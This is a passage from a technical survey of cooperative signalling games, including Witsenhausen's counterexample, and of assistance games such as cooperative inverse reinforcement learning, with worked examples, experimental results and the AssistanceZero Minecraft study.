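Longer blocks let the players get close to this limit. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, for example, the players draw up a numbered list before the game of about 2⁴⁵³ random sequences of guesses for the receiver to make. The list has far fewer entries than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible toss sequences, but nearly every toss sequence agrees with some entry in roughly 874 places.

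During each block, the sender finds a good entry for the next block and transmits its number with its guesses in the 126 or so rounds that the receiver gets wrong and with its choice of about 63 other rounds to spoil. The receiver compares the sender's guesses with the tosses, works out the number, and plays that entry in the next block. The players need a small margin for error, and they play the first block without any information, but both losses become negligible as the blocks get longer and more numerous. Information theorists call this block-Markov coding. The construction proves that the limit is attainable, but it isn't practical, because nobody could search a list of 2⁴⁵³ entries.

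Cuff and Zhao found that the limit stays the same even if the receiver never sees the tosses. The receiver then cannot tell which rounds the sender spoiled, so the players need a different code. They sort the sender's possible sequences of guesses into numbered groups. The sender picks a sequence that fits the current tosses well from the group whose number the receiver needs. The receiver can identify the group from the sender's guesses alone.

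### The information constraint

Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, extended the analysis to games in which communication may be costly, limited or both. In each round there is a state X, the sender takes an action A, the receiver takes an action B, and all three may affect the common payoff. The states are independent draws from the same distribution, and the sender knows all of them in advance. Over a long game, any plan produces some average pattern, meaning a probability for each combination of X, A and B. The players can achieve a pattern exactly when it satisfies the *information constraint*

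H(A | X, B) ≥ H(X) − H(X | B).

The right side of the constraint measures, in bits, how much the receiver's action depends on the state. The left side measures how much the sender's action can still vary once the state and the receiver's action are fixed, and this variation carries information about later rounds. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains the constraint as a rule that the receiver cannot use more information than the sender sends.

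The players can therefore find the best average payoff by searching over probabilities for the combinations of X, A and B, which is much easier than searching over plans for the whole game. For example, suppose the coin game pays 1 whenever the receiver is right and deducts c whenever the sender is wrong. If the receiver is wrong with probability p and the sender with probability q, the average payoff is 1 − p − c · q. The best pattern makes the two kinds of error independent, and the constraint becomes H(p) + H(q) ≥ 1.

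| Loss from a sender's error, c | How often the sender errs | How often the receiver errs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

When errors lower the payoff only slightly, the sender should make many of them. When c is 0, the sender's guess has no direct effect on the payoff, so the sender can use every guess to tell its partner the next toss.

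The constraint also applies when messages don't affect the payoff but there are too few of them to distinguish every case. Suppose the troops are equally likely to land at any of four places each night, the sexton can show one lantern or two, and he and his partner succeed only if they prepare for the right place. If the sexton knows only that night's landing place, the best code succeeds half the time. If he knows the landing places for many nights ahead, the two men can use one long code for all of them. The limit on their success rate is about 0.81, which solves the same equation as in the coin game.

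Wittur's own contribution is to let the payoff depend on two consecutive rounds. A captain might lose time, for instance, if he has to move his men from one bank to the other between nights. A good choice of action then depends on what the receiver will need to do next as well as on the present state. In Wittur's more general model, the state may also respond to what the players have done. The constraint then becomes

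H(X, A | B, previous round) ≥ H(X | previous round).

Wittur proves that every achievable pattern satisfies this condition. The proof of the converse covers only patterns that meet further requirements, one of which is that the state is independent of the previous round. For other patterns, the condition still limits what the players can achieve, but they may not be able to reach that limit.

*Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (2015) applies coded actions to radio networks. A transmitter's power level affects the network's performance and can also convey information to other transmitters.

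### The coin game in the laboratory

García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, in *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, tested the coin game with 90 pairs of students in Valencia. Each pair played the 55-round game twice, with a new sequence each time. Sixty pairs could chat online for three minutes before each game, when the sender did not yet know the sequence. The other thirty could not chat.

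Without communication, a pair that plays sensibly should score 27.5 on average. Naming the next toss in every second round would raise this to about 34, and blocks of three to about 39. *Efficient coordination in the lab* (2019), the published version of the study, calculates that blocks of three are the best block code for a game of this length. The table gives the average number of rounds won.

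| Group | First play | Second play |
|---|---|---|
| No chat (30 pairs) | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Chat, first session (30 pairs) | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Chat, second session (30 pairs) | 31.2 | 32.1 |

García-Gallego and colleagues conclude that some pairs without a chat communicated through their guesses. They cite five pairs in the first play, averaging 31.6, whose sender seemed to make deliberate mistakes and whose receiver seemed to respond. The evidence is weak because the researchers classified the pairs after seeing how they played, and the sequences were not perfectly balanced. In the six sequences the computer drew, the more common side came up between 29 and 34 times, so a receiver who always named that side could have done as well by luck. Over both plays, the pairs without a chat averaged 26.2, less than they should have scored with no communication.

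The evidence is stronger for pairs that could chat. In the second play of the first chat session, pairs won an average of 35.2 rounds. A receiver who always named the same side could have won at most 34 rounds with any of the six sequences, so at least some of these pairs must have passed information through their guesses.

The chat records from that session show how they learned to do it. In the first chat, most pairs agreed only to name the same side throughout. Before the second play, one pair agreed to start with 1. The sender would switch when a long run of zeros was coming, and the partner would then switch too. Only 2 of the 30 pairs planned to use deliberate mistakes as signals for later rounds, which the best plans rely on. Some pairs also improved on their agreement during play. Two others signalled as agreed but earned no more than they could have by always naming the same side,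 because the sender signalled too often and the partners coordinated badly.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the coin game, the receiver sees exactly what the sender did. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which the receiver sees the result of the sender's action only through noise. Each player acts only once, yet researchers are still working on the problem.

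We can picture two players who must bring a cart to the zero mark on a track. The cart starts at a random position X₀, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first player sees X₀ exactly and pushes the cart by U₁, which costs k² · U₁². The cart is now at X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second player sees this position with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and then moves the cart back by U₂ at no charge. The players also pay the square of the cart's final distance from zero, so together they want to minimise

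J = k² · E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²],

where E stands for the expected value. The second player's best response is to set U₂ equal to the expected value of X₁, given what they see.

The first player has exact information but is penalised for pushing, while the second player has poor information but can push without penalty. The first player can reduce the final error by moving the cart closer to zero or by moving it to a position that the second player can recognise.

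In many problems with squared losses and normally distributed noise, the best rules are linear, meaning that each player multiplies what they see by a fixed number. Radner's theorem establishes this for some team problems, but it does not apply here because the first player's push changes what the second player sees. Witsenhausen proved that nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones.

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) identifies k = 0.2 and σ = 5 as the most studied case. Suppose the first player uses a linear rule that moves the cart to X₁ = α · X₀. The expected cost is then

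J = k² · (1 − α)² · σ² + α² · σ²/(1 + α² · σ²).

The players can reach the lowest value, 0.96, in two ways. When α is about 0.958, the first player barely moves the cart, and the second player's poor view causes almost all of the loss. When α is about 0.042, the first player pushes the cart nearly to zero and is penalized for almost all of the distance.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first player pushes the cart to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. These two points are ten standard deviations of noise apart, so the second player can almost always tell which one the cart is at and move it to zero. The first player still has to push the cart, but usually not very far. The total cost falls to 0.404.

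*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) compares the cost of this rule with those of later improvements. The table adds the best linear rule.

| First player's rule | Cost of pushing | Cost of the final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with α = 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Push to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
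| Push to +3.99 or −3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Push to one of four levels on each side of zero | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

Adding levels shortens the average push but puts the levels closer together, so the second player confuses them more often. The first player faces the same choice as a sexton who divides a map into districts, but also physically moves the state to the middle of its category.

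Kron and colleagues found the last rule in the table by alternating best responses, much as the sexton and captain can improve a code one side at a time. This procedure can stop at a poor rule, so they first solved the problem with a high cost of pushing, k = 3, and then lowered k in stages to 0.2, starting each time from the previous solution. The steps appeared when k had fallen to about 0.4 to 0.6. The levels in the final rule are not quite flat, because the first player leaves a little of the original variation within each one. The rule's total of 0.1669 was the lowest known at the time.

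Nonlinear rules can outperform the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Lu and Li (2026) credit this result to Mitter and Sahai in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. For example, when k is 0.01 and σ is 100, the best linear rule has a cost of about 1. If the first player pushes the cart to the nearest multiple of 10, the pushing adds about 0.0008 to the cost. The second player misreads the position only if the noise exceeds 5, which happens less than once in a million tries. The total cost is about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the linear cost.

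*Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) reports that Witsenhausen's two-point rule beats the best linear rule for only some combinations of noise and variation in the starting position. Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear rules are optimal. By their account, linear rules are optimal for every positive k if σ is at most 1/2. The cart's position then varies so little compared with the noise that creating distinct levels is not worth the push. For larger σ, linear rules are optimal only if k is above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows.

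Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98 when σ is 5, far above the values of k at which Kron and colleagues saw steps appear. The two findings are compatible if nonlinear rules bring only a tiny gain over much of the range in between. Lu and Li searched numerically over 192 combinations of k and σ and found rules that beat the best linear one in 39 of them, all on the side of the boundary where their theorem allows it.

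Lu and Li also claim that below the threshold, the first player's exact optimal rule has no simple description. If the rule moves the cart from x to f(x), the ratio f(x)/x does not approach any limit as x grows. This excludes any rule made from finitely many polynomial pieces. The result concerns only the exact optimum, so simple rules may still come very close to it.

### Planning from what both players know

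In all these games, what an action reveals depends on the rule the player used to choose it. If the sender in the coin game names heads, the receiver learns about the next toss only if the sender was using that round to announce it. The sender's best rule in turn depends on what the receiver will infer. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, explain that this circular dependence between strategies and beliefs makes games with signalling hard to solve.

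Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed a method for teams that removes this circularity. They divide what each player knows into *common information*, which all players have, and *private information*, which only that player has. In the coin game, past tosses and guesses are common information, and future tosses are the sender's private information.

The next step is to imagine a planner who knows only the common information. Before each round, the planner gives each player a *prescription*, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. The players then follow their prescriptions. Because the planner knows the prescriptions and sees the actions, it can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the private information.

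The players do not need a real planner. Each has the common information, so each can work out the planner's choices alone, provided they have agreed how to break ties. They also lose nothing by planning this way. Any strategy tells a player what to do for each combination of common and private information, so once the common information is fixed, the strategy becomes a prescription that depends only on the player's private information.

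The two players' problem thus becomes a decision problem for one planner, whose belief about the private information summarises everything relevant in the past. Let π be that belief and V_t(π) the highest payoff the planner can expect from round t onwards. Then

V_t(π) = max over prescriptions of E[payoff in round t + V_{t+1}(π′)],

where π′ is the belief after the planner has seen the actions and any other new common information. The planner starts with the last round and works backwards.

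We can apply this to a coin game with two tosses. In the second round, the sender should name the correct side and the receiver should name the side that the planner thinks more likely. If that side has probability p, the round is worth p. In the first round, the planner has no reason to prefer either side for the receiver, so suppose it has the receiver name heads. The table compares three prescriptions for the sender.

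| Sender's first guess | Expected score, round 1 | Expected score, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Name the second toss | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Name the first toss if it is heads, otherwise the second | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

With only two tosses, none of the sender's 16 possible first-round prescriptions earns more than 1.25 in total, so the best possible average is 5/8. The strategy in the last row reaches this average in a different way, with the sender signaling only when the receiver's guess has already lost the round.

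The drawback of the method is the number of prescriptions the planner must search. With n tosses, the sender may have any of 2ⁿ sequences in mind, and a first-round prescription must assign a guess to each. There are therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ prescriptions, or 256 for three tosses, about 4 billion for five, and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ten. The planner would also have to solve the later rounds for every belief that might arise. The method reorganises the search but cannot remove the difficulty that Pynadath and Tambe described for teams in general.

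Ouyang and colleagues adapt the approach to players with different interests. A single planner can no longer choose for everyone, so they look for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given its beliefs and the others' strategies, and the beliefs are consistent with those strategies. They search for it by working backwards through the common information. Their proof that such an equilibrium exists covers only some of these games.

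When players share a payoff, the planner's task is much smaller if only one player has private information and that information never changes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has this structure, so it also reduces to a problem for a single planner.

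## Assistance games in which the human holds the information

In an assistance game, the sender is a human who knows what they want, and the receiver is an assistant, often a robot, that doesn't know what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known version of this game, usually called CIRL.

The name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* recalls that researchers once discussed a naive plan to infer human values from a large record of human behaviour and then train an AI to pursue them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in applying these methods directly. First, a robot that sees someone fetch coffee every morning could learn to want coffee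 itself, when it should learn to bring them coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the methods assume people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wanted help would show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

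### The rules of the game

A CIRL game goes as follows.

1. Chance picks a starting *world state* x and a *reward parameter* θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players see x, but only the human sees θ. Both know the probabilities.
2. The human chooses an action a_H and the robot chooses an action a_R. Each then sees what the other did, and both receive the reward R(x, a_H, a_R; θ).
3. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. The players return to step 2, and θ stays the same.

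The robot's rule can use everything it has seen of the world and of both players' actions, but not θ or the rewards. The players want the pair of rules that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ · R(x_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)],

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The table matches the parts of this game with those of the lantern game.

| Signalling game | CIRL |
|---|---|
| State, which only the sender sees | Reward parameter θ, which only the human sees |
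| Message | Human's action |
| Receiver and its action | Robot and its action |
| Nothing else changes | World state, which both players see |
| One message, then one action | Many steps |

A plain signalling game is the special case of an assistance game in which the human acts once, the robot then acts once, and the human's action doesn't affect the reward. In general, the human's actions do affect the reward, so a more informative action may earn less. Because the human's preference θ persists, the robot can keep using what it learns, which makes early information more valuable. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, by contrast, the preference can change every round. The robot can also act to learn, for instance by trying something to see whether the human corrects it.

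### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game in which each player acts once to illustrate the value of teaching. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human makes (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number is paperclips and the second is staples. The robot sees what the human made and then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0).

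The robot's expected reward from each choice depends only on m, its average estimate of θ. Making only staples is worth 90(1 − m), making 50 of each is worth 50, and making only paperclips is worth 90m. So the robot should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

A human who ignored the robot would compare payoffs of 2(1 − θ), 1 and 2θ. They would make two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. They would make one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. Suppose the robot expects this behaviour. After two staples, its average estimate of θ is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. After two paperclips, the estimate is 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. After one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

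A human who anticipates these responses should compare the total rewards instead.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making two paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. The human should therefore choose (1, 1) when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. When θ is 0.49, this choice yields 0.02 less than making two staples on the human's own items, but 4.1 more on the robot's.

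The robot's responses are still best after this change. The average θ is now about 0.22 when the human chooses two staples, and still 1/2 when the human chooses one of each. The two rules form an equilibrium, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the optimal one.

A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each over a slightly wider range, starting at 4/9, or about 0.444. But if θ is 0.445, the human loses 0.11 by making one of each, and the robot's better choice adds only 0.05, so sending the signal lowers their shared payoff.

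The average gain from teaching is small here, because θ falls in the relevant range only 11 percent of the time. A human who ignores the robot earns the pair 69 on average, and a human who teaches earns 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28.

The human's actions directly affect the payoff, which also rules out babbling in this game. A robot that ignored the human would always make 50 of each item. The human would then make whichever item they preferred, so the robot could do better by paying attention. However, partial pooling is still possible. If the robot would respond to one of each by making 90 staples, the human has no reason to make one of each. The robot then never learns that its response is a bad one, and the pair earns 69.

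### Planning with one belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the common-information method to search for the best pair of rules. Since θ is the only private information, the planner chooses a single action for the robot and a prescription for the human that covers every possible θ. After seeing the human's action, the planner rules out every θ for which it had prescribed a different one. If b is the old belief, each remaining θ gets the new probability

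b′(θ) = b(θ) / (total old probability of the remaining values).

This is also the robot's belief about θ, and the human can work it out too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of rules depends only on θ, the current world state and this belief, so the players don't need to remember earlier states and actions.

The planner faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. It needs to track only the world state and θ. With 100 world states and ten possible values of θ, there are 1,000 combinations, however long the game lasts. For a general team, the planner would also have to consider everything each member might have seen privately, and the number of possible histories grows with every step. CIRL is therefore much easier than the general team problem, although a POMDP can still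 be very hard to solve.

The calculation also assumes that someone can instruct both players before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, and that the players still have to coordinate if several pairs of rules are equally good. They suggest that the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

### Demonstrations that teach

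In a common form of robot training, a person demonstrates a task and the robot later performs a similar task alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. If the human demonstrates as though the robot weren't there, the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But the human's best response to that robot may be a different demonstration, as the office supplies example shows.

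Finding the exact best demonstration is slow in larger tasks, so they use an approximation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as closeness to certain places, and that θ gives the weights. The human chooses the path τ that maximises

reward of τ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's total for each feature, φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets the importance of teaching.

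They tested this with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid. In the second half of each game, the robot started at a random place and moved on its own. The reward had either three or ten features, and they tried 500 random values of θ for each type of demonstration. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ, and measured the estimate's accuracy in two other ways. The teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures, with p below 0.0001. On the two accuracy measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten.

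In one example, a map has two good areas. A human who only wants a high reward goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A human who wants to teach the robot visits both areas, which gives it a better picture of the whole map.

How much the robot learns from a demonstration also depends on how it expects the human to behave. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different preferences would lead to the same path, and the human cannot show the robot which one is right. The robot lost the least when it expected behaviour between these extremes. In all of these tests, the simulated human knew how the robot made its inferences, which a real person might not.

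### Faster planning

The number of prescriptions still makes planning difficult. If the human has three actions and θ has six possible values, there are 3⁶ = 729 prescriptions for the human. With three robot actions, the planner must consider 2,187 combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to consider only the three robot actions.

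They start with a plan for the robot that specifies its present action and how it will continue after each thing the human might do. The human knows θ and the world state, so the planner can calculate their best response to this plan instead of trying every prescription. If the plan's present action is a_R, its value is

V(x, θ) = R(x; θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) · V′(x′, θ).

The sum is over the next world states x′. T gives their probabilities, and V′ is the value of the plan the robot will follow after a_H. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds an optimal pair of rules.

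They tested it on a cooking game in which the players earn 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The table gives the time needed to find the robot's best rule when there are two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
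| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

In some solutions, the human communicates by doing nothing. Suppose a sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat, which both dishes need. A human who isn't trying to teach picks at random among the ingredients their dish needs. If the robot sees them prepare bread, it gives soup a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. Under the best pair of rules for the human and robot, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but it shows the robot that the human doesn't want soup. In games with three ingredients and various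 numbers of recipes, the best pair always made the right dish, whereas a human who didn't teach and a robot that didn't expect teaching failed up to half the time.

### Noisy teachers and pragmatic robots

Perfect teaching is a lot to ask of people. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already solved small CIRL games with a human who makes mistakes. Their human is *pedagogic*, which means that they consider what their actions will teach the robot. The robot is *pragmatic*, which means that it expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. The human chooses each action with probability

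P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(a_H; θ)),

where Q is the expected reward for the team after that action and β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. If one of two actions gives a 0.5 higher chance of success, the human prefers it by odds of about 1.6 to 1 when β is 1, and about 12 to 1 when β is 5.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · b(θ). Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, so Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of rules that fit each other at each step, working backward from the end of the game. The rational speech act model describes a similar exchange, but its speaker tries to give the listener the right belief, while the human here teaches only as far as it helps the team.

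The table gives the chance of success in a cooking game with four recipes.

| Reliability of the human, β | No teaching, and robot expects none | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

When β is 5, the teaching pair does better than a pair with a perfectly rational human who doesn't teach. When β is 1, the human's actions are so erratic that neither pair does well.

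Fisac and colleagues note that more than one pair of rules for the human and the robot may work together. If a human can press a red or blue button to request a red or blue object, the robot could learn to bring the object of the same colour or the object of the other colour. Both codes are equally good mathematically, although people would probably settle on matching colours.

Some evidence suggests that people teach when they have a reason to. *Showing Versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people changed their behaviour when teaching, in ways that fitted a model of a deliberate teacher. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes the second experiment, in which 60 participants each moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty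 for stepping on it. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk over safe tiles repeatedly.

Ho and colleagues also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning worked better on the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumes nobody is teaching. So a robot may benefit from a human's teaching even if it isn't designed to expect it.

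### Helping before the goal is certain

Many systems first estimate what a person wants, then act on that estimate. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A robot in an assistance game can learn and help at the same time. In the cooking game, it prepares the meat while it waits to find out which dish the human wants. It can also put off a question until the answer would change what it does.

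*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on another result from Shah's group. If the human's rule is fixed, the robot can treat the human as part of its environment, and finding its best response becomes a single-agent POMDP. Designers therefore don't have to assume that the human follows the optimal joint policy, but they still need to supply a rule for the human, and the robot's help may suffer if that rule is wrong.

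### When the robot wrongly expects a teacher

The main objection to CIRL is that real people don't follow the human half of the optimal joint policy. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse for a robot to expect teaching from a human who isn't teaching or to miss the teaching of one who is. They call a human *literal* if they only pursue the reward and *pedagogic* if they also teach, and they give a robot the same label as the kind of human it expects.

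One example is a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on some grass, but knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the robot sees the human on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, is certain that it is forbidden.

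Suppose crossing the grass earns both players 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and staying off earns 0. A literal robot then always crosses, because even after it sees the human on the pavement, the expected payoff from crossing is 3 · 1/3 − 1 · 2/3 = 1/3. A pedagogic robot crosses only if the human did.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
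| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

The best result comes from a pedagogic pair, and the worst from a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every common-payoff game. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that are best responses to them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second requires only that the human's teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

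A literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but a pedagogic robot may still be the better one to build. In the grass example, a pedagogic robot gains 0.5 over a literal one when the human teaches and loses 0.25 when the human doesn't, so its expected payoff is higher if more than a third of people teach.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

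Some of the people who were supposed to teach may not have done so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even then, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

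A model of people that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the demonstrations much better, but it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. In nine observations, people with goal A choose actions 1, 1 and 2, and people with goal B choose 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Two models agree about people with goal A but differ about those with goal B.

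| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone with goal B chooses 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that someone with goal B chooses 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Robot's belief in goal B after seeing 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but Model 2 gives the more accurate belief when the robot sees action 2, after which the goal is B in two cases out of three. This happens because the robot's prior treats the goals as equally likely, although B is twice as common. With the right prior, Model 1 would also give a belief of 2/3 in B. A designer who checks only how well a model predicts actions could miss this kind of mistake.

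Malik and colleagues had also studied mismatched pairs, in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They averaged results over robots trained to expect perfect or noisy humans. With a pedagogic human, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time, even if the human was noisy. With a human who didn't teach, success fell to about 70 percent, or about 40 percent if the human was also noisy. In a small pilot study with real people, they saw some encouraging signs of teaching, but they describe the study as very preliminary. Milli and Dragan instead suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

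### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues reply to the objection by taking the human's rule partly from data. They built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house to be built. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect change. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies used about ten goals or fewer. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are not available at any given moment.

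The researchers compared eight models of the human. Two learned to build by maximising the reward, and three learned to imitate recordings of five people over 18 sessions. The other three used piKL, which plans ahead for a high reward but stays close to the imitated behaviour. The table shows both reward-maximising models and one version of each of the other two methods. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted the actions of people building alone.

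| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes, building alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models build much faster than people and predict people's actions badly. The imitation model predicts individual actions best, but its small errors add up and it falls behind people in building. The researchers chose piKL, which comes close to people in both building speed and individual actions.

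They then looked for the assistant's best response to a fixed model of the human. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard method that learns from trial and error, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing and never got far enough to benefit from inferring what the human wanted.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from choice. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, then picks an action that leads to good results in the simulations. During training, the network also learns to choose such actions without simulating, and in tests with an imitation model of the human, the assistant did just as well this way.

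The researchers compared this assistant with two trained by imitation, using the piKL model as the human. One predicts the human's next action and acts when it is confident, much like code-completion programs. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, which resembles an early stage in training chatbots.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
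|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Breaking the block corrected part of the mistake and also let the assistant infer how high the walls should be.

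This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without an optimal joint policy. But the assistant is fitted to one model of human behaviour, and the comparison with people covers one kind of task with a clear goal. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar method for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a description of the user's task. A second model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more questions when a request is unclear, but they have not yet built it.

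### Relying less on the human's teaching

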